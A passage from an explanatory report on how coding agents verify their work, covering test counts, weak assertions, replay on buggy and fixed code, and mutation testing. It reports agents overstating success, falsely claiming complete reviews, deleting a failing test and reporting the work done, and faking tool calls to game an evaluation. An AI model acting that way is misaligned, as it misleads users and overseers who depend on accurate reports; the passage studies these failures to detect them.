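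Leaving the decision to the agent did not help. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B at its first pass whether to submit, it chose to submit in only 6–7% of 439 cases. Yet in 61–72% of the cases where it chose to continue, its patch already passed the hidden tests. A team that wants a stopping rule is better off replaying its own agent's runs and counting how often work after a pass repairs the patch and how often it breaks it.

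### Why the number of tests says little

How often an agent writes or runs tests is a poor measure of how well it checks its work, though it is much simpler to count than replaying and grading candidates. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 runs on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 created new test files in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most issues, 74.4%, and wrote test files for 83.6% of them.

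These models differ in many other ways, so we cannot tell from this comparison what the tests contributed. Each model usually wrote tests at similar rates on solved and unsolved issues. Agents ran their new tests more often on unsolved issues, an average of 6.45 times versus 4.82 on solved ones, presumably because hard issues lead to more attempts.

Many of the test files also contained few assertions. For all five models that wrote enough files to compare, print statements outnumbered assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and 5 assertions per solved issue. An assertion fails automatically when the value is wrong, but after a print the agent has to read the value and recognise the mistake. For the date routine, printing "5 March 2026" exposes the bug only if the agent notices that the month is in English.

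Chen and colleagues then changed the prompts for four models. They told two to write at least one new test file and the other two to write none.

| Model | Instruction | Issues on which it started or stopped writing test files | Issues solved, before and after | 95% interval for the change, in points | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
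| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of issues solved is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 new issues and failed 27 that it had solved before. Each condition ran only once, so much of this change in which issues it solved may be ordinary variation between runs.

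The experiment shows that telling an agent to write more test files is a poor way to get more issues solved, at least for these models from late 2025. Tests may still be useful. The intervals for Kimi and DeepSeek include losses of about six points, and some of the original runs used a different version of the scaffold. The count also leaves out checks typed directly into the command line and runs of the project's existing tests. GPT-5.2 may therefore have checked a great deal without leaving a test file, and a model told to write none could do the same.

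Cuadron and Gupta included the existing tests and got a similar result. They took 600 submissions from earlier runs of five models, of which 300 had failed the hidden tests for their request and 300 had been accepted. They then used fixed rules to identify what the agent had done before each submission.

| Before submitting, the agent | Failed submissions | Accepted submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ran tests | 99.7% | 98.7% |
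| Ran the project's test suite | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Wrote a test | 21.7% | 10.0% |
| Saw a test fail | 76.7% | 62.3% |
| Had a passing last test run | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Had a passing last run and claimed success | 61.3% | 49.7% |

Every behaviour in the table was at least as common before a failed submission as before an accepted one. The differences for running the suite and for a passing last run are small enough to be chance. The difference for writing a test is too large for that, with the odds of having written one about 2.6 times as high among the failures. The likely reason is again that agents write more tests when a request is hard. A training team that rewarded the number of tests would be rewarding a behaviour that was more common before failures in this sample.

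The number of checks an agent runs therefore does not measure how well it checks. It does not even show whether the agent used the results it had. In at least 43 of the 300 failed submissions, a test that failed in grading had already appeared in the agent's own test output, and it was still failing the last time it appeared there.

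## Recognising perfunctory checks and unsupported claims

To judge an agent's checks, a reviewer has to compare what each check did with what the agent reported. Many documented cases come from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, which draws on real conversations in which a user challenged a report and the agent admitted the error. The paper sorts 339 such claims into four categories. Overstated successes are by far the largest, followed by misreported observations (13.3%), faulty technical explanations (12.4%) and evidence credited to the wrong source, object or version (8.3%). A few claims fall into two categories. Errors that users notice easily are probably overrepresented.

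### Weak assertions on the normal case

In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write tests for existing code. They ran each set of tests twice, first on the working code and then with the tested code replaced by a stub that does nothing. Good tests pass the first time and fail the second.

One task involved `handle_mail_rule`, a function in the document manager paperless-ngx that applies a user's rule to the messages in a mailbox. The stub replaced the function's body with `return 0`. GPT-5.4 had tested the function on messages that had already been read, while the reference tests used messages that the function had to change.

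| Test | Expected result | Working function | `return 0` | Exposes the stub? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: messages already read | Return value is 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Agent: messages already read | Call counter is 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Agent: messages already read | Mailbox holds 2 messages | 2 | 2 | No |
| Reference: mark messages as read | Call counter is 2 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Reference: delete messages | Mailbox holds 1 message | 1 | 3 | Yes |

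The agent's test would probably catch a function that reprocessed old messages. But a working function does nothing in the situation the agent chose, so an empty function would pass the test too.

A reviewer can spot this pattern by asking which assertions would still hold if the function body were deleted. Suspicious assertions include those that expect zero, an empty list, an unchanged count or merely no exception. Raghavendra and colleagues found that the tests that missed the stub were often extensive but had weak assertions. Agents mostly tested what a function should do, and rarely what it should leave unchanged. Stronger models wrote fewer tests and did better. Weak checks are also common in bug fixing, where nearly half of the comparable passing checks that Xu and Wu replayed carried no information about the bug.

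### A build or import taken as proof of behaviour

A successful build shows that the code compiles, and a successful import shows that a module loads, but neither shows that the feature works. The sign of an unsupported claim in a trajectory is that the agent's final report describes something as working, starting or displaying when its last relevant command was a build, a type check or a run against a stand-in for the real system.

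In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested its initialisation with a mock client, which imitates the program the plugin belongs to. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. It hung when the user tried it. Another agent ran the code checker Biome but kept only the output line with the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none). The agent reported "All clean", but a later run found a formatting error. Biome prints that line even when it finds problems, so a reviewer should also look for commands that discard part of a check's output.

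Reading the finished code is a poor substitute for running it. In *AgentSWE*, 157 of 270 recorded test runs of newly built agents failed outright, nearly all by exiting with an error or timing out. A model also graded the agents' source code without running it. With the weakest builder's agents excluded, the code grades averaged 44.2 out of 100 for agents that later scored zero and 45.8 for the others.

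### One part reported as the whole

When an agent uses words such as "all" and "complete", its report should be checked by comparing what the user asked for with what the agent changed. One agent was asked to add a domain dropdown to a page. It changed a form component, passed a build and reported "All changes are in place", but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text fields. Another agent raised a service's default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user that a new search would show every serious finding. The user interface set its own limit of 100, so the new default had no effect there.

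*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* measured this pattern with the OverclaimBench benchmark. Twelve agents reviewed collections of files in five scenarios, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs, and the prompts asked them to report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as opened if the agent's tools had returned even one line unique to it. By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and did not disclose the gap in another 27.5%.

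The researchers had planted defects in the files to see what the gaps cost.

| Coverage and report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened, gap not disclosed | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened, claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened, admitted the gap | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. The false claim probably did not cause the misses, since agents that admitted they had not opened every file missed even more. Detection depended on reading the evidence, as agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others. Admitting that the review is incomplete still helps, because the user can then examine the remaining files, which a false claim of complete coverage gives them no reason to do.

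### A check run before the last edit

A test result applies to the version the agent tested. If the agent edits the code afterwards, the reviewer needs either a new run or a good reason to think the edit could not affect the result. In *AgentSWE*, six final reports on agents built from scratch conflicted with the builder's records. Four of the six contained assurances about code that had never run in its final form.

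For deployed software, the reviewer has to compare version identifiers as well as the order of events. One agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed for an older commit and the new build had not yet started. An agent can also report changes that are missing from the version it delivers. A GPT-5.5 builder in AgentSWE described safer file writing and better input handling, which it had added in its fourth round of work, but the delivered version came from the third round and had neither.

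### Success claimed without looking again

Some agents report success right after their last action, without rereading the file or checking the screen again. The best measurements of this come from the related setting of robot control. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex simulated manipulation tasks, such as finding a fake coin with a balance. A separate program scored the outcome without showing the agents the score.

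Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed episodes by claiming success, and Codex 70.9%. An analysis of 23 of the 30 tasks found that Claude Code had made no new observation before 69.7% of its false claims, and Codex before 92.1%. Yet the failure was often visible in images the agents already had. A judge in a fresh context, given only the last of those images, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's failures and 80.9% of Codex's. The judge for Codex used the same underlying model as Codex itself.

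Looking again therefore helps only if the agent also checks whether the whole task has succeeded. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks of individual grasps and placements, but their reported percentages imply that agents still claimed success in 13 of 16 failed episodes, compared with 14 of 16 without the checks. Robots also fail in ways that software does not, for example when a grip slips, so false completions on desktops and phones are better evidence about computer-use agents.

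### Attempts counted as results

An agent may get the total in its final report by counting its commands or edits rather than by inspecting the final state. One agent reported that it had updated seven locations with a tooltip, but at one of them, a chart button, it had only imported the tooltip component and never displayed it. A reviewer can catch this by recounting from the final state.

The agents that builders delivered in the editing tasks of *AgentSWE* made similar mistakes when they ran. One reported applying a workspace change exactly once, but the environment recorded no local change. Another made 53 calls through a newly added feature. The product rejected all of them, yet the run still passed the benchmark's basic validity checks. In 13 of the 33 editing runs that produced a working submission, the delivered agent reported outcomes that its own logs or state contradicted.

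### Does a catalogue help a reviewer?

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* provides some evidence that giving a model categories of unfaithful claims helps it find them. Its FaithDetector uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the preceding trajectory, guided by four such categories. On 2,356 human-labelled claims, it flagged 87.0% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.9% of its flags were right. The same model, when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, flagged 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of its flags were right. The two procedures also differed in other ways, such as the required form of the answer, so the categories may account for only part of the improvement.

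One of FaithDetector's false alarms shows that a reviewer can be too strict. An agent reported that installing packages had created a lock file, which records the exact versions installed. The file had been absent beforehand and the installation had succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because the installer normally creates that file. Under their rules, a missing test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

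### Comparing the rates

Published rates of misreporting range from 0.1% to over 80%, largely because the studies count different things. For example, two studies drew on SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.2% of 435 work reports, while *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions.

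The first figure includes any false or unsupported claim about the work, even a wrong explanation of how a tool behaves. Zhang, at the research organisation Transluce, counted an episode as severe only if it was flagrant or had significant consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight to production. Zhang also tuned the judge model to avoid false alarms. The full study covered about 8,600 sessions, including Transluce's own, where the rate of severe overselling was only 0.1%. Across both collections the rate was about 1%, so the study's headline figure of around 2% describes SWE-chat alone.

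| Study | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* | Reports with an unfaithful claim | 435 work reports | 37.2% |
| Zhang | Sessions with severe overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| Zhang | Sessions with severe overselling | 3,627 Transluce sessions | 0.1% |
| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* | False claims of full review, or undisclosed gaps | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
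| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* | The same | All 1,140 reviews | 54.6% |
| *AgentSWE* | Reports that the builder's records contradict | 61 final reports | 14.8% |
| *AgentSWE* | The same | 40 reports of completion | 22.5% |
| Bai and colleagues, Claude Code | False claims of success | Failed episodes | 82.1% |
| Bai and colleagues, Claude Code | The same | Claims of success | 26.0% |

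The two rates for Claude Code describe the same robot episodes. Most failures ended in a false claim of success, but most claims of success were true because most episodes succeeded. Someone reading a completion report needs to know what share of such reports are false. A team training an agent to report honestly should track the share of failures that the agent misreports, because an agent that fails less often will make fewer false claims even if it is no more honest.

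In AgentSWE, 22.5% is a low estimate of how many completion reports were wrong about the work, because a report counted only if the builder's own records contradicted it. A delivery that later failed the hidden tests was not enough. In OverclaimBench, at least 53% of explicit claims to have reviewed everything were false, even assuming that every agent that opened all the files made that claim. But the scenarios were designed to require thorough reading, because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how often agents overclaim in everyday use.

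### Why agents overstate their work

Limited context is the easiest explanation to test. In OverclaimBench, every collection fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Limited context therefore cannot explain most of these claims, although a model may still fail to use something in its context. The robot results support the same conclusion, since a fresh copy of Codex's model recognised most of the failures that Codex had reported as successes. However, the copy was asked directly, whereas the agent had to think of the question itself.

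Context may matter more when an agent delegates work, because the agent may see only a helper's summary. In a separate experiment, OverclaimBench tested six of the agents with helpers required. The agents more often opened every file, but depending on the model, 83–100% of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

Habit is harder to test. Software projects contain many messages saying that everything passes, and a model may reproduce them whether or not they are true. None of these studies varied the training data, so they cannot show how much this contributes. However, the models misreported in very different ways. When Grok-4.6 left files unopened, it usually did not mention them, and it claimed a complete review in only 9.8% of cases. When Claude Opus 5 left files unopened, it claimed a complete review in 59.0% of cases and otherwise admitted the gap. Imitating the same public text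 would not readily produce such a difference, so later training probably plays a part.

A habit of reporting completion could also form during reinforcement learning. If the training tasks are easy enough that the agent always finishes them, its reports of completion are always true. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* suggests that an agent could then learn simply to report completion, and keep doing so on longer tasks that it leaves unfinished.

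The best-supported explanation for unsupported claims is that rewards favour finishing, though much of the evidence is indirect. OpenAI blamed its graders for o3's false claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes a training run that shows how such a reward can work. A model learning to simulate tool output began to add assurances of success, which raised a judge's scores without making the simulation more accurate.

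OpenAI tried to remedy the problem in o3 by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for honestly admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. Rewards may still be the cause, because the reviews were possible but tedious, and training on impossible tasks may not carry over to them.

Some agents misreport things they have just acknowledged. In one of Zhang's sessions, an agent converting a set of integration tests deleted one that kept failing. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning immediately before the final summary, but then marked the integration tests as converted. The trajectory doesn't show whether the agent meant to mislead or thought the deletion too minor to matter, since it had also reasoned that most of the core functionality was intact.

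*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* recounts an incident that provides stronger evidence of deliberate deception. OpenAI agents tried to game an evaluation, and the evaluation organisation METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. By contrast, an agent that claims success without checking again may not know that the task has failed.

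## Testing whether a check could have failed

A reviewer can often tell that a test is too weak by reading it, but a training pipeline has to assess thousands of checks automatically. It can do this by deliberately introducing a fault into the work and rerunning the check. The check has counterfactual sensitivity to that fault if the result changes, and is perfunctory for that fault if it still passes.

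For a bug fix, the original code is the obvious version to run the check on because it already contains the bug. A pipeline can also remove the agent's patch or add a small fault to working code.

### Replaying a check on three versions of the code

Xu and Wu's replay method BSG-VA, published in July 2026, runs each check on three versions of the code: the buggy original (B), the candidate state (S) and the gold fix (G).

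Suppose the agent has changed four lines of the date routine, written a test file and run it. The harness records the command, its result and the state of all files at that moment. It then splits the agent's changes into a production patch, which contains the four changed lines, and a test-only patch, which contains the test file and anything else the test needs. The harness starts a fresh container for each of the three versions, adds only the test-only patch and repeats the command. If it copied all the agent's changes onto the buggy code, it would also copy the fix, and the code would no longer be buggy.

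A check that passed in the original run gets one of four roles, depending on its results on the buggy code and the reference fix. The examples below assume a candidate that prints German dates correctly, still prints Japanese dates in English, and prints "2026-03-05" when it doesn't recognise the locale. The last column gives the number of checks in each role in Xu and Wu's experiment.

| Role | Buggy code | Candidate | Reference fix | Example | Checks |
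|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-discriminating | Fail | Pass | Pass | The German date is "5. März 2026" | 1,007 |
| Candidate-specific | Fail | Pass | Fail | An unknown locale gives "2026-03-05", where the developers chose an error message | 370 |
| Regression-only | Pass | Pass | Pass | The output is a string | 1,141 |
| Misleading | Pass | Pass | Fail | The Japanese date is "5 March 2026" | 30 |

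A candidate-specific check may reflect a reasonable design choice, as in the table, or a mistake, like the test that expected "5 März 2026" without the full stop. Only running the check on the reference fix exposes such a mistake.

### How often passing checks miss the bug

The experiment ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 Python tasks, producing 643 runs with 3,730 checks. The analysis excluded 797 checks that had not passed, 15 that gave a different result when repeated on the same candidate, and 370 that could not run properly on one of the other versions. Of the 2,548 checks that remained, 46.0% were regression-only or misleading, so they could not have exposed the reported bug.

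Most runs also contained better evidence. In the baseline runs, where the agent received no feedback, 72.9% had at least one check that failed on the buggy code. Among the baseline runs that submitted a patch, 48.1% had passing results both from checks that fail on the buggy code and from checks that don't, and the agent sees the same "passed" for each. In 23.8% of the baseline runs, the agent submitted a patch after collecting similar passes, none of which came from a check that could detect the bug.

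A patch submitted on such evidence can still be right, but the roles did help predict which runs solved their issue. A statistical model given only information about the task scored 0.52 at ranking solved runs above unsolved ones, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the roles raised the score to 0.69. Some of this improvement may arise because bugs that are easy to reproduce are also easy to fix.

The 46.0% covers only checks run after the agent's first edit to the production code. If an agent reproduced the bug before editing and never repeated the test, that test is not counted, so the share over whole runs could be lower. The roles also depend on the reference fix being complete, and sometimes it is incomplete.

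### Telling the agent what the replay showed

Xu and Wu then tested whether agents check better when they learn whether their checks pass on the buggy code. Each task ran twice in each of three conditions. In the baseline, the agent received no messages. In the reminder condition, each new passing check triggered a message asking the agent to consider whether the check was sensitive to the reported behaviour. In the feedback condition, the message was similar in length and advice, but also included whether the check passed on the original buggy version. Comparing the last two conditions separates the effect of this information from the effect of being prompted to think.

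| Share of runs | Baseline | Reminder | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted with comparable passes, none discriminating | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| Had at least one check that failed on the buggy code | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Solved the issue | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

Feedback reduced submissions on inadequate evidence by 7.8 percentage points compared with the reminder (95% interval 2.7 to 12.9). Before the experiment, Xu and Wu had set 10 points as the smallest effect that would matter in practice. The estimate is below that threshold, but the interval includes it. The feedback very probably changed how the agent checked its work, but the change may be too small to be useful.

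The share of issues solved did not change detectably (the interval for the change ran from −3.7 to +4.7 points), but the experiment was probably too small to show a realistic gain. Feedback improved the evidence in about 8 runs out of 100. If a third of those runs had a wrong patch, roughly the overall failure rate, and the agent repaired half of them, it would solve only about one more issue in 100. Candidate-specific checks also counted as good evidence, so an agent could satisfy the feedback with a test that merely restated what its own patch did.

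Two smaller replications, each on 20 of the tasks, gave weaker results. One used a scaffold that requires a plan and a verification phase before submission. Only 8.3% of its baseline runs ended on inadequate evidence, compared with 18.9% for the same tasks in the original scaffold, so there was little room for improvement. Feedback did 3.1 points better than the reminder, but the interval included zero. The other replication used GPT-5.6 Terra, whose baseline rate was 40.5%. The reminder alone lowered the rate by 7.5 points, and feedback did 2.5 points worse than the reminder, with an interval of almost 19 points either way. These replications are too imprecise to show whether the extra information in the feedback helps with other scaffolds or models. The reminder is simpler to try first, although the replays took a median of only 11 seconds per run.

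### Comparing the code with and without the patch

Agents working for real users have no reference fix, but they can always undo their own patch to recover the original code. Mohsin and colleagues use this in differential verification, which scores each reproduction of the bug by its results with and without the patch. The procedure solved more issues than eight independent samples did.

A reproduction that fails without the patch and passes with it scores 1.0, or 1.2 if the project's existing tests also pass and the reproduction executes the changed lines. A reproduction that passes with the patch but gives no usable result without it scores 0.3. If it passes both with and without the patch, it scores zero and the search abandons that location in the code. The search can stop once a reproduction scores at least 1.0.

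Some of these rules are debatable. A reproduction that passes with and without the patch is a bad test, but the location may still be right. The procedure also treats a failing project test as a problem that predates the patch, so a patch that breaks something can still score 1.0 and end the search.

The larger weakness is that there is no reference fix to test against. In Xu and Wu's data, 1,377 checks failed on the buggy code and passed on the candidate fix, but 26.9% of them also failed on the reference fix. Comparing patched and reverted code would accept all 1,377. The comparison reliably filters out the string test, but it can't detect when the code and the test are based on the same misreading.

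Agents seldom make this comparison for the tests they leave in a patch. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 18 models' successful solutions to SWE-bench Verified issues. In 52.0% of 5,439 patches that edited tests, the agent wrote all the surviving tests after the last necessary code edit. The run showed a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards for only 8.7% of the patches. That share was 38.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. A test written after the fix may still detect the bug, but the agent has never seen it fail.

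A test can fail when the whole patch is reverted and pass when the patch is in place, yet leave parts of the patch unchecked. Goel and colleagues removed code from finished patches one block at a time, leaving a block out if the agent's own tests and the project's regression tests still passed. They removed 863 blocks this way, more than half of which the patches needed.

### Failures that are not evidence

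A test can fail on the old code for reasons unrelated to the bug. Suppose the fix adds a helper function called `month_name` and the agent's test imports it. The import fails on the old code simply because the helper does not exist there yet. Xu and Wu exclude such cases as not comparable, along with timeouts, missing temporary files and containers that did not start. A pipeline that checked only the exit code would count all of these failures as detecting the bug.

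A test can also go from failing to passing because its environment changed. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) describes a system that runs the same tests on the version that introduced a bug and the version that fixed it. Because each version may need its own dependencies and settings, the system also examines why the tests failed and what the commits changed to judge whether the fix caused the different result.

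The agent's patch can also prevent a test from starting. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent that edited a function in the web framework Django and used a name it had not imported. Django's test runner calls the same function during startup, so it crashed before reaching either requested test suite. The agent still claimed a fix. In another case, an agent working on the test tool pytest deleted the return value of a neighbouring function, and pytest could no longer start. When Gao restored that line, the tests ran, and the one for the reported bug failed. Gao records a run that never reaches its test as unknown, rather than as a pass or a failure.

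### A wrong patch with the right pattern

Even a genuine fail, pass, pass pattern can mislead. Gao found an example in Django issue 13516. Django's command-line tools write their output through a wrapper around the output stream. Calling `flush()` on the wrapper should send any buffered text to the stream, but in the buggy version it had no effect.

The developers' test replaces the stream's flush function with a mock that records calls. It writes "Working...", calls `flush()` on the wrapper, writes "OK", and then asserts that the mock recorded at least one call. Devstral Small 2 gave the wrapper a working `flush()` and passed. Qwen3-Coder-30B left `flush()` broken and made every write flush the stream instead. It also passed, because the test's two writes triggered the recorded calls.

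Gao distinguished the patches with two more checks. One clears the mock's record after the first write and then calls `flush()`, so only that call can satisfy the assertion. The other writes to an output object that has no flush function; Django had previously accepted such objects.

| Version | Developers' test | Clear the record, then flush | Write to an output without flush |
|---|---|---|---|
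| Original code | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Reference fix | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Devstral's patch | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Qwen's patch | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Qwen's patch failed to fix the bug and introduced a new crash. Yet Qwen's and Devstral's patches get the same three results on the developers' test, so no rule based on those results alone can distinguish the patches. Gao notes that this doesn't refute BSG-VA, which records more than the pattern of results.

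The test was even weaker than that, because with the correct patches it still passed after Gao deleted its call to `flush()`. Python flushes the wrapper when discarding it at the end, and the mock recorded that flush too. The case concerns one issue, and Gao doesn't estimate how common such tests are. Still, it suggests a precaution when writing checks with mocks, which is to clear earlier records immediately before the action under test.

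### Mutation testing

The original bug is only one way for the code to be wrong. Mutation testing tries many others by making small changes to working code, such as swapping `+` for `-` or reversing a condition. Each changed copy is called a mutant. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the working code and fails on the mutant.

A kill matrix records which tests kill which mutants. The invented example below is for a date routine that now works in every locale. Its tests are the string test, the German test and a test that British English still gives "5 March 2026".

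| Mutant | String test | German test | English test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns nothing | Killed | Killed | Killed |
| Shifts every month name by one | Survives | Killed | Killed |
| Drops the full stop in German dates | Survives | Killed | Survives |
| Prints Japanese dates in English | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Checks `month > 0` in place of `month >= 1` | Survives | Survives | Survives |

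The fourth mutant survives because no test uses a Japanese date, so the matrix shows which test to add. No test can kill the fifth, because months are whole numbers and the two conditions always agree. Such a copy is called an equivalent mutant and should not count against the tests. Without it, the three tests together kill three of four mutants, or 75%, and the German test alone kills the same three.

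Nobody has a general way to identify equivalent mutants, so researchers use approximations. Mohsin and colleagues, who use mutants in a training reward, keep only those that fail the grading tests. This filter removes equivalent mutants, but also any real fault that the grading tests miss. They also count a kill only when an assertion fails, so that a test can't earn credit by crashing.

In one of their examples, a test killed all eight mutants of a patch to the plotting library Matplotlib. Eight is a small number. If a fixed test kills all of M mutants drawn independently from some population, the 95% upper limit on the share it would miss is:

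1 − 0.05^(1/M)

For eight mutants the limit is 31%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 mutants. The formula also assumes that nobody adjusted the test to the mutants. In the example, the agent could revise its test until no mutants survived, so the 31% limit is less certain than it appears.

### How many mutants agents' tests kill

Goel and colleagues measured kill rates on 1,962 mutants of code that agents had written for 271 solved issues. The tests the agents added killed 68.1% of the mutants, the older tests in the same files killed 45.6%, and the grading tests killed 77.1%. The agents' tests also killed 102 (22.7%) of the mutants that the grading tests missed.

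These rates probably overstate how well agents catch their own mistakes. The sample contains only solved issues, where the agent had understood the problem. A random mutation is also unrelated to what the agent believes, whereas a real mistake may come from a false belief and so appear in both the code and the test. Mohsin and colleagues' trained model rejected 91% of mutants of the kinds used in its training, but only 74% of wrong patches from other systems' genuine attempts.

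Comparing kill rates across studies is risky. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) points out that a kill rate has no validated absolute scale and is mainly useful for ranking test suites of similar size. In its two main protocols, Claude's tests and the human-written tests of Django and the data library pandas all killed between 45% and 53% of mutants. These results support the claim that the Claude and human-written tests are similar, but don't show that either are good enough.

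A suite can kill more mutants just by containing more tests. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, removed the human-written tests from 240 projects and had three coding agents write new ones. All three agents' suites killed more mutants on average than the originals. But Claude Code wrote about seven times as many tests as the humans had, and each of its tests covered 2.2 lines of code, compared with 8.5 for a human-written test. The agents' advantage shrank on larger projects, and on the largest ones Codex only matched the human suites.

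Mutation testing also treats the current code as correct. If the date routine still had its bug, a test asserting that the German date is "5 March 2026" would pass and kill many mutants of it. Pasternak and colleagues found related problems in 75 of 675 test-writing runs by Codex. In some, the agent recognised that the code's behaviour was wrong but still wrote a test that preserved it. In others, it weakened an assertion until it no longer checked the intended property.

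### Faults that the test inputs never reach

A mutant can survive because the assertion is too weak or because the input never triggers the fault. Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, show why the difference matters. They studied a component that assembles a chat's visible history from messages that arrive over several channels, sometimes twice or out of order. They wrote a correct version, a version with every defect they had in mind, and eleven checks. The correct version passed all eleven and the defective one failed eight, so the checks worked by the usual standard.

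Xu and Tao then removed only the safeguard that recognises already processed events from the correct version. All eleven checks still passed, including two meant to test repeated delivery. The repeated events in those two checks carried sequence numbers, so a separate safeguard rejected them as out of date. Xu and Tao added a twelfth check that delivers the same fragment of text twice without a sequence number. Only the missing safeguard could have stopped the second copy.

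Xu and Tao froze the twelve checks and obtained ten new mutants from an adversarial reader who knew the checks' titles but had not seen their inputs. The checks caught five. Xu and Tao then compared the internal state of each missed mutant with the correct version's and found two reasons for the misses.

Three of the faults never had any effect during the tests, so stronger assertions on the same inputs could not have caught them. For example, one mutant ignored case when comparing session names, but no test used two names that differed only in case. The other two faults corrupted the component's internal records, but the corruption never affected anything the checks covered. One of these mutants stored only the most recent event, and no test repeated an event after a different one had arrived. Either a new input or an assertion about the internal records would have caught it.

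Xu and Tao listed the kinds of input that were missing and predicted which surviving mutant each would expose. They then added five inputs, reusing the existing assertions, and the checks caught all five surviving mutants, as predicted. This shows that telling an agent to write more assertions can be the wrong advice when it needs a different input. Because Xu and Tao chose the inputs after studying those mutants, the result doesn't show how well the improved checks would catch new ones.

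### Regression checks and new features

A regression-only check can show that a patch has broken something else, even though it can't show that the bug is gone. In another of Gao's cases, two models repaired a pytest function that looks up recorded warnings. Both changed the matching rule from "this type or a subtype" to exactly this type. The patch passed the two checks the models had been given, and both models reported a fix. But it failed existing pytest tests, because a request for any warning no longer found a more specific one. Those tests pass on the original code and on the reference fix, so BSG-VA would class a pass on them as regression-only. The check that exposed the crash in Qwen's flush patch has the same pattern. A pipeline should therefore require at least one bug-discriminating check without discouraging regression-only ones.

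However, a check that passes on every version is not necessarily a useful regression test. Gao also examined five scripts in which agents tested a simulation of the relevant code. The scripts passed on the original, the candidate and the reference fix, although the real behaviour was correct only with the reference fix. One script imported Django but mocked the database query, so the code that needed fixing never ran. Mutation testing can distinguish real regression tests from simulations, because a real regression test will fail on some mutants of the code it covers, while a simulation will pass on all of them.

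For some changes, the old code offers no useful comparison. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) runs the tests for coding agents' performance fixes on the slower original code to see whether those tests guard the improvement. An ordinary test of the output passes on the original too, because slow code can still be correct. One fix was replaced in the sample because it added a new function beside the old code, so no earlier version did the same job. New features generally have this problem. Their tests fail on the old code simply because the feature isn't there.

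Pasternak and colleagues' vacuous-test rate is the share of tests that still pass on do-nothing stubs, like the one that GPT-5.4's mail-rule tests failed to expose. Measuring it requires neither an old version of the code nor a reference fix. The rate was lowest in Python, higher in C++ and highest in Rust, and on average it was highest for Claude Code. But a weak test can still fail on a stub. In Python the stub returns `None`, which is not a string, so even the string test for the date routine would fail on it and count as a working test. For a new feature, running the tests on mutants of the finished code is more demanding.

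## Giving the agent an environment where tests run

Replays, stubs and mutants only help if the tests can run. Tests need an environment with the right language version, libraries, system packages, services and settings. If one of these is missing, the run may end before it reaches the test, and the agent learns nothing about its code. An agent that keeps getting such results in training has no reason to rely on tests.

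### How a broken environment looks in the log

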